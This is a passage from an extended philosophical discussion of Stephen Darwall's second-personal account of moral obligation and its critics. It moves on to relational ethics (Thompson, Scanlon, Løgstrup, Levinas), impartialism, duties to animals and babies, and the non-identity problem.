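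He then argues that a consideration is a *moral* reason only if it tends to make an act obligatory or wrong. Most people would explain obligation the other way round, by starting with moral reasons and working out what they together require. On Darwall's account, the badness of your pain may be a good reason for the man to move, but to show that it is a moral reason, we have to show that it tends to make him accountable for not moving. Darwall cites Parfit's suggestion that Sidgwick's principle, that we should promote what is good from the point of view of the universe, might be better regarded as a rival to morality than as a moral view. Utilitarians may not like this, but they can keep every reason they had to do good, as long as they stop calling those reasons moral.

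Darwall's other late conclusion, which matters more, is that we can't coherently blame someone for doing what we think he had sufficient reason to do. Paul Gauguin left his family and went to paint in Tahiti. You can think less of Gauguin while accepting that the paintings gave him sufficient reason to go. But if you blame him for going, then according to Darwall you must also think that they did not. It follows that nobody has sufficient reason to do wrong.

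Foot would have disagreed, since she thought a person could act wrongly without having any reason not to. If, as Parfit's middle position holds, you may have sufficient reason to save your own life rather than several strangers, then Darwall's claim about blame implies that you are not obligated to save the strangers, even though the outcome would be better if you did.

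## Objections to Darwall and his replies

In 2007 the journal *Ethics* published a symposium on Darwall's book, with criticisms by Korsgaard, R. Jay Wallace and Gary Watson and a reply by Darwall. Others have criticized the book since, but Darwall has conceded little. Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, quotes him saying in 2009 that he didn't think any of the criticisms had made him want to change "anything fundamental". The most common criticism concerns the example of the man standing on your foot.

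### Which comes first, the demand or the reason?

Darwall thinks that when you tell the man to get off your foot, he has a second-personal reason to move. If he didn't have this reason before you spoke, he owed you nothing until then, and someone who tramples on a person too frightened to protest does her no wrong. If he did, you seem only to have reminded him of it. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* traces this dilemma to two claims central to Darwall's project, that second-personal address gives people reasons they would not otherwise have had and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way.

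Wallace and Ariel Zylberman think Darwall has to say that demands come before obligations. As Schaab (2022) explains in *Moral Obligation*, they object that many obligations, such as the obligation not to enslave people, don't seem to depend on whether anyone demands that we comply. It is more natural to say that slaves may demand their freedom because it is wrong to enslave them. Zylberman calls this the Problem of Antecedence. Darwall has used a similar objection against Pufendorf's view that obligations come from God's commands. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, Chapter 2* quotes the version Darwall borrowed from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Ralph Cudworth, who wrote that nobody had ever founded all his authority to command on a law of his own making.

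Wallace denies that what we owe one another rests on anyone's authority to demand it. Darwall's own examples support him, since a private has no duty to do push-ups until the sergeant orders them, but a man standing on your foot had a duty not to step there before you demanded anything.

David Enoch objects that requests and orders only trigger reasons we already had. Peter sets out his argument in *Second-personal Reason-giving* (2015). If I tell you that tomorrow is your grandmother's birthday, I only inform you of a reason to call her. A pedestrian who steps into the road triggers a reason, because drivers already had a reason to stop if anyone started to cross, and now they have to. Enoch thinks that if he asks you to read a draft of his paper, he likewise triggers a general reason you already had to do what he asks, within limits. We then don't need a special kind of reason to explain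 what he has done. Peter grants that Enoch may be right even about Darwall's example of someone stepping on your foot. She keeps second-personal reasons for cases where we can't tell from the other reasons what we ought to do, which gives them a much smaller place than Darwall did.

Schaab thinks the critics have misread Darwall. On Schaab's reading, our obligations depend on what people can *legitimately* demand, not on what they happen to demand. A slave who doesn't dare to speak could legitimately demand her freedom, so her owner already wrongs her. Darwall would add that the moral community has a standing demand against slavery, and that anyone who complains joins in that demand.

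This covers people who are too frightened to make a demand or who stay silent, but it leaves open what makes a demand legitimate. If the demand for freedom is legitimate because slavery is wrong, then the demand again explains nothing. Schaab answers that the standards for legitimate demands are internal to the practice of making them. Similarly, if you assert something false, you have failed by the standards of assertion, whether or not a moral rule also forbids it. Anyone who makes a demand has to suppose that the other person could make it of himself, and a demand that can't meet this condition fails by its own standard.

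Schaab's answer probably resolves the dilemma, but it requires Darwall to give up the idea that your saying "Get off my foot" creates the man's obligation. People create obligations by what they say only where they have some authority over the matter, as when a sergeant gives an order. So Wallace seems right that orders are a poor model for obligation in general.

It doesn't follow that we can do without authority altogether. Schaab argues that if the man's duty is simply a basic fact about what he must do, you can point it out to him, but only as advice. It remains unclear why he has to answer to *you*.

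### Can a community demand anything?

Douglas Lavin, the reviewer who raised the example of duelling, doubts that the moral community is the kind of group that can demand anything. He contrasts two kinds of group. If three strangers are in the same storm, "We are in a snowstorm" only combines a separate fact about each of them. But two people can play patty-cake together only if both think they are playing it, and Lavin thinks a group like this can make promises and complaints. Darwall's moral community doesn't seem to be either kind. Most of its members haven't met, and it can never be mistaken, because its perspective is the moral point of view. Lavin worries that "The moral community demands that you keep off people's feet" is only a colourful way of saying that you must keep off them. Alien anthropologists could measure everyone's conduct against the same norms for fun, without holding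 anybody to account.

In his 2007 reply, which Schaab quotes in *Kant and the Second Person*, Darwall says that the moral community is a "regulative ideal", an idea we use to make sense of our ethical thought and practice, and not any actual group of human beings. He has also pointed out that a second-personal demand doesn't need a second party, since people can hold themselves to account when they are alone.

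This reply concedes that nobody is speaking when the moral community makes a demand, and claims only that any competent person would be entitled to make it. That claim still has content, because someone who resents you thinks that you owe her an answer, and Lavin's anthropologists don't think so. But it leaves Darwall in much the same position as Sidgwick with his point of view of the universe, since both need a standard that would hold even if nobody occupied the point of view.

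Lerm argues that Darwall has no acceptable account of this standard. We accept that a demand gives us a reason only if we take it to be valid, so Darwall has to explain what makes a demand valid. Lerm considers whether validity might rest on independent reasons, authority, or something like a contract, and finds none of these satisfactory. It's easy to see why. If independent reasons make the demand valid, they seem to be what gives us reason to act, and the demand adds nothing. If authority does, the explanation stays within Darwall's circle of four concepts. The contract looks most promising, and Darwall does appeal to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. But people reject a principle because of what it would do to them, and an impartialist will say that these effects are what matter.

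Lerm also thinks that realists, who hold that moral reasons exist independently of our demands, can explain accountability better than Darwall does. We feel guilty about things nobody else knows about, and bystanders blame people who have done nothing to them. Darwall can answer that in both cases people exercise the authority they have as members of the moral community. Lerm's question about validity is harder for him, because he must know what members may demand before he can appeal to their authority.

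### Does every demand presuppose equality?

Watson objects that Darwall's premises don't entail that people are equally accountable to one another, and Lerm finds this convincing. In the argument about the sergeant, the unsupported step seems to be the one from the private's authority to hold himself to the order to an authority that he and the sergeant have over each other. A bank clerk who checks her own entries against the bank's rules can hold herself to those rules, and may understand them as well as her manager does, but she has no say in what they are and can't hold the manager to them. Darwall hasn't ruled out that the private is in the same position.

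Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, challenges the same argument with the example of a commander and a soldier who both think it is simply good for inferiors to obey superiors. They believe that rank warrants command and submission, and that the soldier is accountable if he disobeys. He obeys because he accepts this, not because he is afraid. They can distinguish an order from a threat, because someone without the rank couldn't appeal to the same reason. Yet neither needs to think of the other as an equal. Most demands outside morality depend on established ranks or roles, so if these two can make and accept demands without assuming they are equals, it's hard to see how Darwall can argue from demands in general to morality.

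Darwall's best reply is probably to ask why the commander's rank should matter to the soldier. If the commander tries to answer, she has to give him a reason that he could accept as a person who happens to be a soldier, and giving him such a reason is a kind of respect. But she might not try to answer, or he might accept a bad reason because he grew up believing it.

Slavery is a more serious version of the problem. Pauer-Studer reports that Darwall doesn't want to say that slaveholders contradict themselves just by holding slaves. He allows that a slaveholder can abuse his slaves verbally, and defend slavery to other people, without accepting that the slaves are his equals. The slaveholder commits himself to their equality only when he addresses them with a real claim and tries to justify it to them. This concession seems sensible, but it lets slaveholders escape the argument by never treating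 their slaves as people to whom they owe a justification.

Watson's criticism therefore looks sound. Darwall could accept it and start from equality as a moral premise, without changing his view of what an obligation is. But he would lose the claim that anyone who makes demands is already committed to equality. That claim matters to him because he hoped it would give morality a foundation that Kant and Korsgaard could not find in the first-person standpoint.

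### The solitary walker

Lavin asks what mistake someone would be making if they never took up the second-person standpoint. He has in mind a person like Rousseau's solitary walker, who opts out of demands and resentment. Darwall's naive practical reasoner makes this question awkward for him. He needs her to be a possible rational agent, or he can't use her against the Kantians. But if she is possible, we might think her form of rational agency is different rather than defective, just as a red oak is not a defective animal because it can't feel or move about.

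Darwall replies that there are reasons she fails to see. People who have taken up the second-person standpoint have a more comprehensive view, which includes hers. Korsgaard asks whether these are reasons that the naive reasoner already has, or only reasons that she would have had if she had dealt with people in this way. Darwall must mean that she already has them, since he thinks that even universal disrespect couldn't destroy anyone's dignity. He criticises Fichte on similar grounds. As Ware explains in *Fichte’s Voluntarism*, Darwall reads Fichte as saying that I owe you respect because I have chosen to interact with you. Darwall's own view is that I owe it to you as soon as I recognise you as a person. (Ware thinks he has misunderstood what Fichte meant.)

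Even if the reasons exist, the walker may have no reason to look for them. Darwall concedes that someone could coherently avoid making demands, but he points to the psychological pressure to make them. Even Stalin resented his enemies and made up justifications for killing them. Korsgaard isn't satisfied, because if we learn that we are autonomous only by making and answering demands, someone who felt no such pressure might never learn it.

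The walker's accountability and his rationality need separate treatment. If he can understand demands but doesn't care about them, opting out doesn't release him from his obligations, and other people may still hold him to account. His lack of interest is no more an excuse than a driver's lack of interest in speed limits. If he can't understand demands, Darwall should say that we can't blame him, because nobody can be accountable unless he can hold himself accountable.

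Lavin is right that Darwall hasn't shown that the walker is irrational. But Darwall's opponents have the same problem. Sidgwick couldn't show that the egoist was irrational, and Nagel could only call it crazy to ask why a neighbour's pain should matter.

### Whose reasoning is it?

Korsgaard thinks she can do better than this, because people can't opt out of answering to themselves. In her view, when you decide whether to act on a desire, you lay down a law for yourself and are accountable to yourself if you break it, so everyone who deliberates has a "second-personal voice within".

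Korsgaard concedes that this is incomplete, because we need Darwall's second-personal reasons to explain why I owe it to *you* to treat you well. Someone responsible for valuable paintings has a duty to take care of them, but he doesn't owe this to the paintings. We could similarly have a duty to treat people in certain ways without owing it to them, and Korsgaard credits Darwall with a real advance in explaining why we do owe it to them.

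She still thinks that our authority over ourselves comes first. Darwall quotes Kant's remark that I can recognise an obligation to others only insofar as I also put myself under one. Every demand presupposes that the other person can put themselves under an obligation, which naturally suggests that this ability is more basic than anyone's demand. But Darwall thinks we discover that we have it only by making and answering demands.

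Korsgaard also defends Kant's argument for the **categorical imperative**, the principle that you should act only on principles you could will as laws for everyone. Suppose someone says you must keep your promises because God wills it. This binds you only if you must do what God wills. If that depends on some further condition, we can ask why you must meet it, and so on. So if anything binds us unconditionally, some principles must be laws in themselves, and Kant's imperative tells us to act on those.

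Korsgaard argues that if Darwall's naive practical reasoner thinks the principle of promoting the best outcomes binds every rational agent, the reasoner must show that it has to be willed as a universal law. If Korsgaard is right, this doesn't refute the impartialist's principle, but the impartialist has to defend it on Kant's terms.

Pauer-Studer wonders what the second-person standpoint contributes to an agent's reasoning. If the man whose prince orders him to give false evidence obeyed, other people could rightly blame him, but only because he ought to refuse. To find out whether he ought to refuse, he has to work out for himself whether he could will everyone to act as he is thinking of acting. He takes other people's claims into account, but he can do this without talking to them. Pauer-Studer can't find any distinctively second-personal principles that would guide him instead. She quotes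 Darwall himself, who wrote in 2007 that moral reasoning would have to involve "being governed by a formal principle like the Categorical Imperative" if people are to be responsible for reaching the right conclusions.

This concedes a lot about method, but it does less damage to Darwall's account of obligation. Someone who has borrowed money from several friends can work out alone, from her own records, how much she owes each of them. She still owes the money to her friends, and they can ask for it back. In the same way, the man can work out by himself that he must not lie, even though his conclusion is that others are entitled to hold him to the truth. Schaab points out that Darwall rejects only a *merely* first-personal foundation, one that leaves out people's authority over one another.

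So Pauer-Studer seems right about the reasoning, and Darwall about what the man concludes. She also finds a tension in how Darwall connects autonomy with morality. If the man has to accept other people's demands from his own point of view, then his autonomy must also commit him to morality from that point of view, which makes it hard to understand how anyone could freely choose to do wrong. She suggests that Darwall should rely on ordinary critical reflection and on free people's interest in not being subject to someone else's arbitrary will. That would make his view more plausible, but also more like other contractualist theories, which start from what people have reason to agree to.

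### Accountability as a useful practice

An impartialist could accept most of what Darwall says about blame and still defend the practice of blaming by its results. A football referee has to see a foul to award a penalty, and can't award one just because the crowd would enjoy it. But the people who write the rules can ask whether penalties make for better matches, and change the rules if they don't.

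Holding people accountable might work in the same way. You resent the man because he is standing on your foot, not because your resentment will do any good. But we can still ask why people should have to answer for standing on someone's foot and not for wearing shoes we dislike. An indirect utilitarian will say that letting people complain about injuries makes life go much better, but that life would go much worse if they could complain about everything they dislike.

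Results can also matter after someone has done wrong. Suppose your brother insults you just before his wedding. You have good grounds to resent it. A quarrel would ruin the day, which doesn't make him any less to blame but may be an excellent reason to say nothing. Strawson's Point is about which considerations can show that someone is blameworthy, and it doesn't settle when to express blame or which practices of blaming to keep.

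Darwall will still deny that good results give anyone authority over anyone else. But people can be justified in starting a practice without first having a right to start it. Nobody authorised the first people who made promises. Once the practice exists, a promisee can demand what someone promised her, and the practice's usefulness doesn't seem to make her authority any less real.

This reply works less well where the practice doesn't exist. If nobody in a slave society holds slaveholders accountable to their slaves, the impartialist can't say that slaveholders are accountable under the existing practice. She has to appeal to the practice that the society *should* have had. But Darwall also appeals to an ideal moral community, so he can't object that her practice is imaginary. They disagree about how to choose the ideal, and Strawson's Point doesn't show which of them is right. She chooses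 the practice that would do the most good, while he asks what equal persons could reasonably demand of one another.

The impartialist also has to explain why an obligation seems to rule out some options from the start, instead of being one more reason to weigh. Wallace thinks that only relational theories can explain this. According to the University of Passau's *Neuerscheinung zur deliberativen Signifikanz moralischer Pflichten*, Lukas Naegeli disagrees, arguing that philosophers who trace obligations back to ordinary normative reasons can either explain this special role or reject it as an illusion. A utilitarian like Hare can say that people who are good at making excuses do better if they treat some questions as closed.

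The best case against the impartialist is one where accountability would do more good if it excluded some people. Suppose the complaints of a small, despised minority cause so much turmoil that denying its members standing to complain would benefit everyone else more than it would harm the minority. The impartialist would then have to say that the best practice denies them standing. She can reply that such exclusions almost never do good in the long run, and she is probably right. But this reply makes their standing depend on a prediction, much as Juan's devotion to Linda did. Most of us think that the members of the minority have a legitimate complaint whether or not the prediction is true, and Darwall can say so without qualification.

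Pauer-Studer notes Wallace's point that impartial (agent-neutral) reasons might outweigh second-personal ones in a particular case, and so determine what there is most reason to do. Suppose you have promised the dose of medicine to the woman in pain, and then learn that a stranger will die without it. If saving the stranger gives you sufficient reason to break your promise, then on Darwall's account nobody can coherently blame you for breaking it, and you weren't obligated to keep it. So impartial reasons can limit what people may demand of one another. Darwall can reply that the woman's claim is itself a strong reason, and that you can't give her dose away whenever someone else would benefit slightly more. But he can't determine from his four concepts how much more the other person would have to benefit.

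## Relational ethics without accountability at its centre

Wallace rejects Darwall's appeal to authority, but he still thinks we owe things *to one another*. Other philosophers also trace reasons to relations between people without putting demands and blame at the centre. They disagree about which relation matters and whether the reasons it creates are always obligations.

### Wronging someone

Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, adds a passer-by to the case of the trodden foot. A is standing on B's foot, B is in agony, and C could easily pull A away. Most people think that C ought to do it, and B's pain seems to be the reason. Stern sets out Darwall's difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

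1. A person's suffering doesn't give anyone a second-personal reason.
2. Obligations require second-personal reasons.
3. The suffering of others can put us under obligations.

Darwall could reply that B is entitled to demand C's help as well, since B could fairly resent C for strolling past. Stern agrees that C would wrong B by strolling past, but thinks this is already enough for an obligation. If C helps because he sees that he would otherwise wrong B, without ever thinking of a demand, he has still responded to an obligation. Stern therefore suggests giving up the second claim.

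Michael Thompson's 2004 essay "What Is It to Wrong Someone?" distinguishes two kinds of judgment. "X wronged Y by doing A" links two people, while "X did wrong in doing A" is about only one. The first means more than that X did wrong and Y suffered for it. Suppose you promise Anna that you'll open her shop on Sunday, but you stay in bed. Ben walks two miles for milk and finds the door locked. You did wrong and Ben is worse off as a result, but the person you wronged is Anna. Thompson calls judgments of the first kind bipolar. "You had a duty to Anna" and "Anna had a right against you" describe the same relation from each side.

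In *The Moral Nexus* (2019), Wallace argues that moral obligations in general are directed duties, owed to people who have claims on us. A stranger has a claim on you, even if you have promised her nothing, because she is a person whose interests your actions can affect. If you ignore her claim, she has grounds for resentment that a bystander lacks. Accountability still matters to Wallace, but he explains it by the claim, whereas Darwall makes it part of what an obligation is.

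Darwall would ask how a claim can bind you if nobody has authority over you. Stern answers with Raz's idea of an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *The Practical Significance of the Second-Person Relation* (Lewis 2019) illustrates it with someone who would rather lie on the grass watching the clouds than fetch a bucket of water. If he is obliged to fetch the water, his wish doesn't even count against fetching it. Perhaps B's pain excludes C's wish to carry on walking in the same way. It is mysterious how a reason can do this, but Stern thinks Darwall's ideal community of people making demands is no less mysterious.

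An impartialist can accept Thompson's distinction and offer her own explanation of it. Mill held that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect, and that the reason to protect it is general utility. A utilitarian can say that promising works best if the recipient controls the promise, and that this is why Anna has a complaint and Ben doesn't. But Anna isn't complaining on behalf of general utility, and Wallace can say that the utilitarian has explained why it is useful to treat her as wronged but not why she was wronged.

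Thompson thought that two people can wrong each other only if something brings them under a common order, so Wallace also has to explain what does this. If it is a shared practice, it is hard to see how people from societies that have never met could wrong one another. An order based on being human or being rational would cover more people, but Thompson found difficulties there as well. The impartialist doesn't have this problem, since she needs only the fact that one person can affect another's welfare.

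### Terms that nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon explains wrongness by asking what people could justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Consider a principle that lets you keep a painkiller you don't need while a stranger is in agony. She would have to endure the agony under that principle, while you would only lose a pill under the opposite one. Her objection is much stronger than yours, so it would be wrong to keep the pill.

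According to Scanlon, you should care about justifying yourself to her because it is very valuable to live with other people on terms they couldn't reasonably reject. He calls this relation mutual recognition and compares it to friendship.

Darwall objects, in line with Strawson's Point, that this value is the wrong kind of reason for an obligation. It might be good for you and the stranger to recognise each other, but that doesn't entitle her to your painkiller. If you owe her the painkiller, you owe it whether or not giving it to her would gain you a valuable relationship.

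Scanlon can reply that the act is wrong because she could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The value of mutual recognition doesn't make the act wrong but explains why wrongness should matter to us. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard thought there was no good explanation of this, because saying that we should avoid an act because it is wrong explains nothing, while saying that avoiding it benefits us gives the wrong motive.

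The comparison with friendship is meant to avoid both bad answers. When you visit a friend in hospital, your reason is that she is ill and would like to see you. If you went to keep up a valuable friendship, you would be a poor friend. Yet if someone asks why her wishes should matter so much to you, you can sensibly describe what friendship is like and why it is worth having.

This reply answers Darwall's objection about wrongness but does less to explain accountability. A man might understand mutual recognition perfectly well and not want it. Scanlon can still say that the man acts wrongly and fails to appreciate a reason he has, since Scanlon doesn't think reasons depend on what we want. The stranger can show that the man can't justify himself to her. Darwall adds that she is entitled to make him try, and it isn't clear that Scanlon has shown this.

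Impartialists tend to think that appealing to rejection adds nothing. The stranger rejects the principle because of her agony, so we could simply say that the agony makes it wrong to keep the pill. Scanlon can answer that her agony doesn't settle the matter by itself. If the only cure were one of your kidneys, she would suffer just as much, but you could reasonably reject a principle that let her take it. Utilitarians also compare burdens, but they disagree with Scanlon about how to do it, above all when many people each have a little to lose and one person has a lot.

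### Favours and requests

We don't owe one another everything that we have reason to do for one another. Lewis imagines plotting every reason to help someone on a graph, with the size of the benefit on one axis and the helper's sacrifice on the other. We must save a life if it is easy, but we needn't make a large sacrifice to get somebody's dishes washed. A curve somewhere between these cases separates what we must do from what would be kind. Lewis finds it odd to explain the reasons on one side by someone's authority and those on the other by something completely different, when we can hardly tell where the curve runs. This doesn't refute Darwall, because a boundary can be real even if it is blurred, but it is a good reason to look at the help we don't owe.

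In another of Lewis's examples, Beth phones her friend Tamsin and tries to promise to go with her to a fundraising event. The line drops before Tamsin hears her, so Beth hasn't made a promise. But they are still friends, and Tamsin still wants company. Lewis complains that most moral theories explain how such things matter once there is a promise, but have no developed account of how they matter without one.

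Lewis thinks requests are the best example of one person giving another a reason without putting her under an obligation. In *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests* (2018), Sioned is standing for election and wants her friend Ffion to manage the campaign. Ffion and everyone else know this, but Ffion hasn't offered because the job would be stressful and would take her away from her work and family. Then Sioned asks. Ffion still isn't obliged to say yes, but she now seems to have a reason that she didn't have before. That reason can't be that she has learned what Sioned wants, because she already knew.

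Enoch would say that Sioned has triggered a reason of the form "if Sioned asks, Ffion has a reason to help". Lewis agrees, but asks what makes this conditional true, since Sioned has no authority over Ffion. He answers that Ffion values Sioned in a way nobody could require of her. Ffion has to value Sioned herself, so enjoying Sioned's jokes wouldn't be enough. Lewis accepts that such reasons are internal in Williams's sense, since they depend on what Ffion cares about, but leaves open whether moral obligations are internal too.

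This account suits friends better than strangers. Lewis mentions pity for an unfortunate stranger and warmth towards a charming one, but a dull stranger who politely asks you for directions also seems to give you a reason. Lewis could say that the man's being lost gives you a reason to help him, but then his situation is what matters, and you only learn about it from his request.

*What Makes Requests Normative?* (Weltman 2022) argues that a request only reveals what the asker wants. If you ask me for the salt, my reason to pass it is that you want it, and I would have had the same reason if I had found out in some other way. An impartialist can accept this, because you wanted the salt before you spoke, and a want can count equally no matter whose it is. She could say that Sioned's request also revealed that she wanted help badly enough to ask for it despite her pride.

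But people sometimes avoid a colleague who they know is about to ask them to read a draft. This is puzzling if they already know what he wants and his asking can't give them another reason to do it. *The Paper Chase Case and Epistemic Accounts of Request Normativity* (2022) raises this as an objection to Weltman's kind of view, but argues that the view explains such cases better than its rivals. People may avoid the colleague because they don't want to refuse him in person.

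An impartialist can accept that requests create reasons. *How Requests Create Reasons* proposes that a request creates a reason when treating it as one would help you comply with a duty to do the kind of thing requested. For example, you ought to help people but can't help everyone, so it makes sense to pay attention to those who ask. This resembles Raz's account of authority, but Darwall's objection to that account has less force here, because someone who asks you a favour isn't claiming authority over you. One might still doubt that something can become a reason because it is useful to treat it as one.

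### Addressing a You

A request also needs someone who makes it. Lewis describes a caller to a customer service line who answers recorded questions, then realises that a live person asked the last one. The caller may know no more about the problem than before, but is now talking *to* somebody.

In *I and Thou* (1923), the philosopher Martin Buber distinguished two ways of relating to what we meet. When you observe someone and note her height, her usefulness or even her needs, she is an *It* for you, one thing among others. When you address her as *You*, you are no longer collecting facts about her. Buber thought we need the first attitude and that every You must become an It again. But he described love as the responsibility of an I for a You, so on his view the relation itself calls for a response from you in particular.

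Buber's relation between two people requires both to be present, whereas Darwall's needs only a possible second person. In Lewis's example, Mared is dumping an old freezer in a country lay-by when she imagines a faceless stranger catching her and feels horribly guilty. Lewis thinks her relation to this imaginary stranger fits Darwall's account perfectly.

An impartialist will point out that the woman on the phone had feelings before you noticed that she wasn't a recording. We may come to take people's interests seriously by meeting them, but those interests gave us reasons to act before we met them. Buber would say that this turns the woman back into an It with interests. Even so, knowing that you must respond to her doesn't tell you how to respond, or when to hang up because other callers are waiting.

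### A demand that nobody may make

The Danish theologian K. E. Løgstrup said more about what the response should be. *The Ethical Demand* (1956) begins with trust. Children couldn't learn to speak without trusting people, and adults still make themselves vulnerable to one another whenever they talk. So you have some power over anyone you deal with, whether you want it or not. Løgstrup thought their dependence on you involves an unspoken demand that you use this power for their good.

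Løgstrup called the demand one-sided, because the other person has no right to make it and you have no right to ask for anything in return. He also called it unfulfillable, because it requires you to love the other person, and if you had loved them, you would already have acted without a demand.

If she may not make this demand, it is hard to see who does. Darwall says that God does, in *Beyond the Ethical Demand (Book 1); and, Concern for the Other*, a review of one book by Løgstrup and one about him. In Løgstrup's early work, life is a gift from God, and God requires us to receive it in the loving spirit in which he gave it. Darwall wonders how this requirement could bind us unless we already had an obligation to be grateful, or God had authority on some other ground.

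Stern (2019), in *Levinas, Darwall, and Løgstrup on second-personal ethics*, prefers Løgstrup's view that the relation between self and other is one of responsibility instead of command. You obey an order to take out a pension only if you do it because you were ordered to, not because you want a comfortable retirement. But if you give a woman your medicine because she has the authority to command it, Stern thinks you have acted for the wrong reason, because you should have acted for the reason that would justify her command. On Løgstrup's view, you act because she needs the medicine and you are the one who can help.

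Darwall replies that there is more than one way to act for someone's sake. You can respect a woman's authority over her own life by lighting her cigarette because she asks you to, even though it does her no good. Løgstrup's demand is to do what will benefit her, regardless of what she wants. According to Darwall, Løgstrup warned against interfering in people's lives because it often harms them, not because they have a right to be left alone. On that view, parents who could be sure that nagging would do their adult daughter good would have no reason to hold back.

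Like Singer, Løgstrup starts from someone's need and your power to help, and neither requires the person in need to have a right. An impartialist may therefore think that Løgstrup nearly agrees with her. But Løgstrup is concerned with the person whose life is partly in your hands, and he doesn't ask how that person's good compares with everyone else's. If that person's need is what matters, it is fair to ask why the needs of people you'll never deal with should matter less.

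Løgstrup later gave up the idea that ethics depends on a demand. He describes a scene in a Joseph Conrad novel in which a storm traps a West Indian sailor in a flooding cabin. His shipmates despise him, but they risk their lives to get him out without stopping to think. They begin to hate him only when they have time for moral reflection. By this stage Løgstrup regarded duty as a substitute for such spontaneous responses, which he called "sovereign expressions of life". In another example, two secret policemen question a woman about her husband. One is brutal and the other charming, and she has to keep stopping herself from talking openly to the charming one. Løgstrup took this to show how deep our openness to one another goes. But the woman is right to resist that openness, and she needs some other way of judging when to resist it.

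### Levinas and the third person

The French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas also thought that the basic ethical relation is unequal. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), he wrote about meeting another person's *face*, by which he meant more than the person's features. The other person can always say something I didn't expect, so I never fully work him out. Stern explains that for Levinas this person is above me, because he calls me to my obligations and judges me, but also below me, because he is destitute and I have what he lacks. I never agreed to be responsible for him, and I can't make my help depend on his doing the same for me. Levinas criticised Buber for treating the relation as mutual.

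Stern thinks Levinas is somewhere between Darwall and Løgstrup, but perhaps closer to Darwall because Levinas writes so much about command. If so, Levinas faces the same objection, that we should help people because they need it and not because they command it. He could answer that a person's destitution is itself the command, so we don't have to choose between the two reasons, but then it is hard to see what the word "command" adds.

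In his later work, Levinas argued that if there were only two of us in the world, my responsibility to the other person would have no limit. But there is always a third person, to whom I am just as responsible, and what I do for one of them may harm the other. He concluded that I have to compare people who can't in themselves be compared, and that this is why we need justice, laws and courts. Only at this point can I also count myself as someone to whom others owe something. For Levinas, the third person is there from the start. In *Totality and Infinity*, the whole of humanity already looks at me through the other person's eyes. He still thought we should explain justice by starting with responsibility to one person.

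An impartialist explains things in the opposite order, starting from everyone's equal importance and working out what I owe to the person in front of me. In Godwin's fire, she decides whom to save by comparing how much good would come of saving Fénelon or the chambermaid. Levinas would say that I am wholly responsible for each of them and can save only one. This explains rather well why someone who chose rightly might still feel that she had failed the person she left behind. An impartialist can approve of this feeling, since we would worry about a rescuer who didn't have it, but she will probably say that the rescuer has nothing to answer for.

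She can also ask why the third person's claim should limit the first person's. It does so only if neither person counts for more than the other, which looks like the equality she started from. Levinas could reply that he has explained this equality instead of assuming it, since neither of two unlimited claims can be greater than the other. But he gives no rule for comparing claims, so we still don't know whether it matters that Fénelon's writing will benefit thousands, or what to do if two people are in one room and one is in another.

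## Strangers, animals, future people and large numbers

In impartial ethics, the fact that someone's life can go better or worse is enough to give you a reason to act. Relational theories also require something like a demand, a claim or a person to whom you could justify yourself. But newborn babies and dogs can't tell you to stop hurting them, and most of the people our policies will affect don't exist yet. If relational theories can't explain what we should do for them, that is a strong reason to prefer an impartial theory.

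### Babies and dogs

If you borrow my car, your duty to look after it is a duty *regarding* the car that you owe *to* me. Kant thought our duties regarding animals were like this, except that we owe them to ourselves. In his example, a man has his old dog shot because it can no longer work. According to Kant, the man doesn't wrong the dog, but he damages the kindness he ought to show other people.

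This explanation makes the dog's protection depend on a theory about human character. If kicking dogs made a man gentler with people, the explanation would give him no reason to stop. For an impartialist, the reason not to kick a dog is that it hurts the dog, and she doesn't need to decide whether she owes the dog anything.

Darwall can say that adults have obligations regarding babies, because Pufendorf's Point requires only that the person who has an obligation be able to recognise it and hold himself to it. Babies can't do this, so they can't have obligations themselves. Any passenger may still blame a man who stands on a baby's foot. It is harder for Darwall to say that the man wrongs the *baby*, because his argument gives people equal standing on the basis that they can make and answer demands, which babies and dogs can't do.

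One proposal is that someone else holds the authority on their behalf, as the law already allows for children. A guardian can sue for money owed to a child, and the money is still the child's. Scanlon (1982), in *Contractualism and utilitarianism*, asks what a trustee could reasonably reject on behalf of a being that can't speak for itself. A tomato plant or an ant colony could have a trustee too, so he sets conditions. Things must be able to go well or badly for the being, in ways we can compare with how things go for us. There must also be something it is like to be that being, because otherwise there is nobody to justify anything to. A being that can feel pain seems to meet these conditions. Scanlon leaves open whether they are enough, but he finds it extremely implausible to exclude a being from morality merely because it can't follow moral rules or do anything for us in return.

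The trustee still has to know what to demand. An adult's lawyer can ask for instructions, and often has to follow them even when they are foolish. A baby's trustee has little to go on except the baby's welfare, which an impartialist would have considered anyway. When the baby grows up, she can at least say whether she accepts what people decided for her. A dog can never do this, so the authority of a dog's trustee can't come from what the dog would accept.

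The trustee differs from the impartialist in representing one being at a time. Suppose an experiment would severely hurt one monkey but spare each of a million people a mild headache. The monkey's trustee can object that no single person would gain nearly as much as the monkey would lose, whereas the impartialist has to add up the headaches before deciding whether to object.

### People who would not otherwise exist

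The monkey is at least there to have a trustee. Derek Parfit imagined a country that stores its nuclear waste in a cheap but risky way. A thousand years later the waste leaks and cuts short the lives of many people. The policy looks plainly wrong, but it is hard to find anyone with a complaint:

1. A large policy affects whom people meet and when they have children. After a thousand years, the people alive are not the ones who would have been alive under a safer policy.
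2. The people whom the leak kills had lives worth living.
3. If the country had chosen the safer policy, they would never have existed.
4. So the risky policy wasn't worse for them, and it wasn't worse for anyone else either.

This is the **non-identity problem**. It challenges an idea many people find attractive, that what is bad must be bad for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson's quip that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

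In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz discusses at length a smaller example from David Boonin. Wilma's doctor tells her that if she conceives now, her child is likely to be incurably blind, but if she first takes a cheap pill every day for two months, the risk will be no more than average. Wilma can't be bothered to wait, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, a sighted boy called Rocks. Pebbles wishes she could see, but is glad to be alive.

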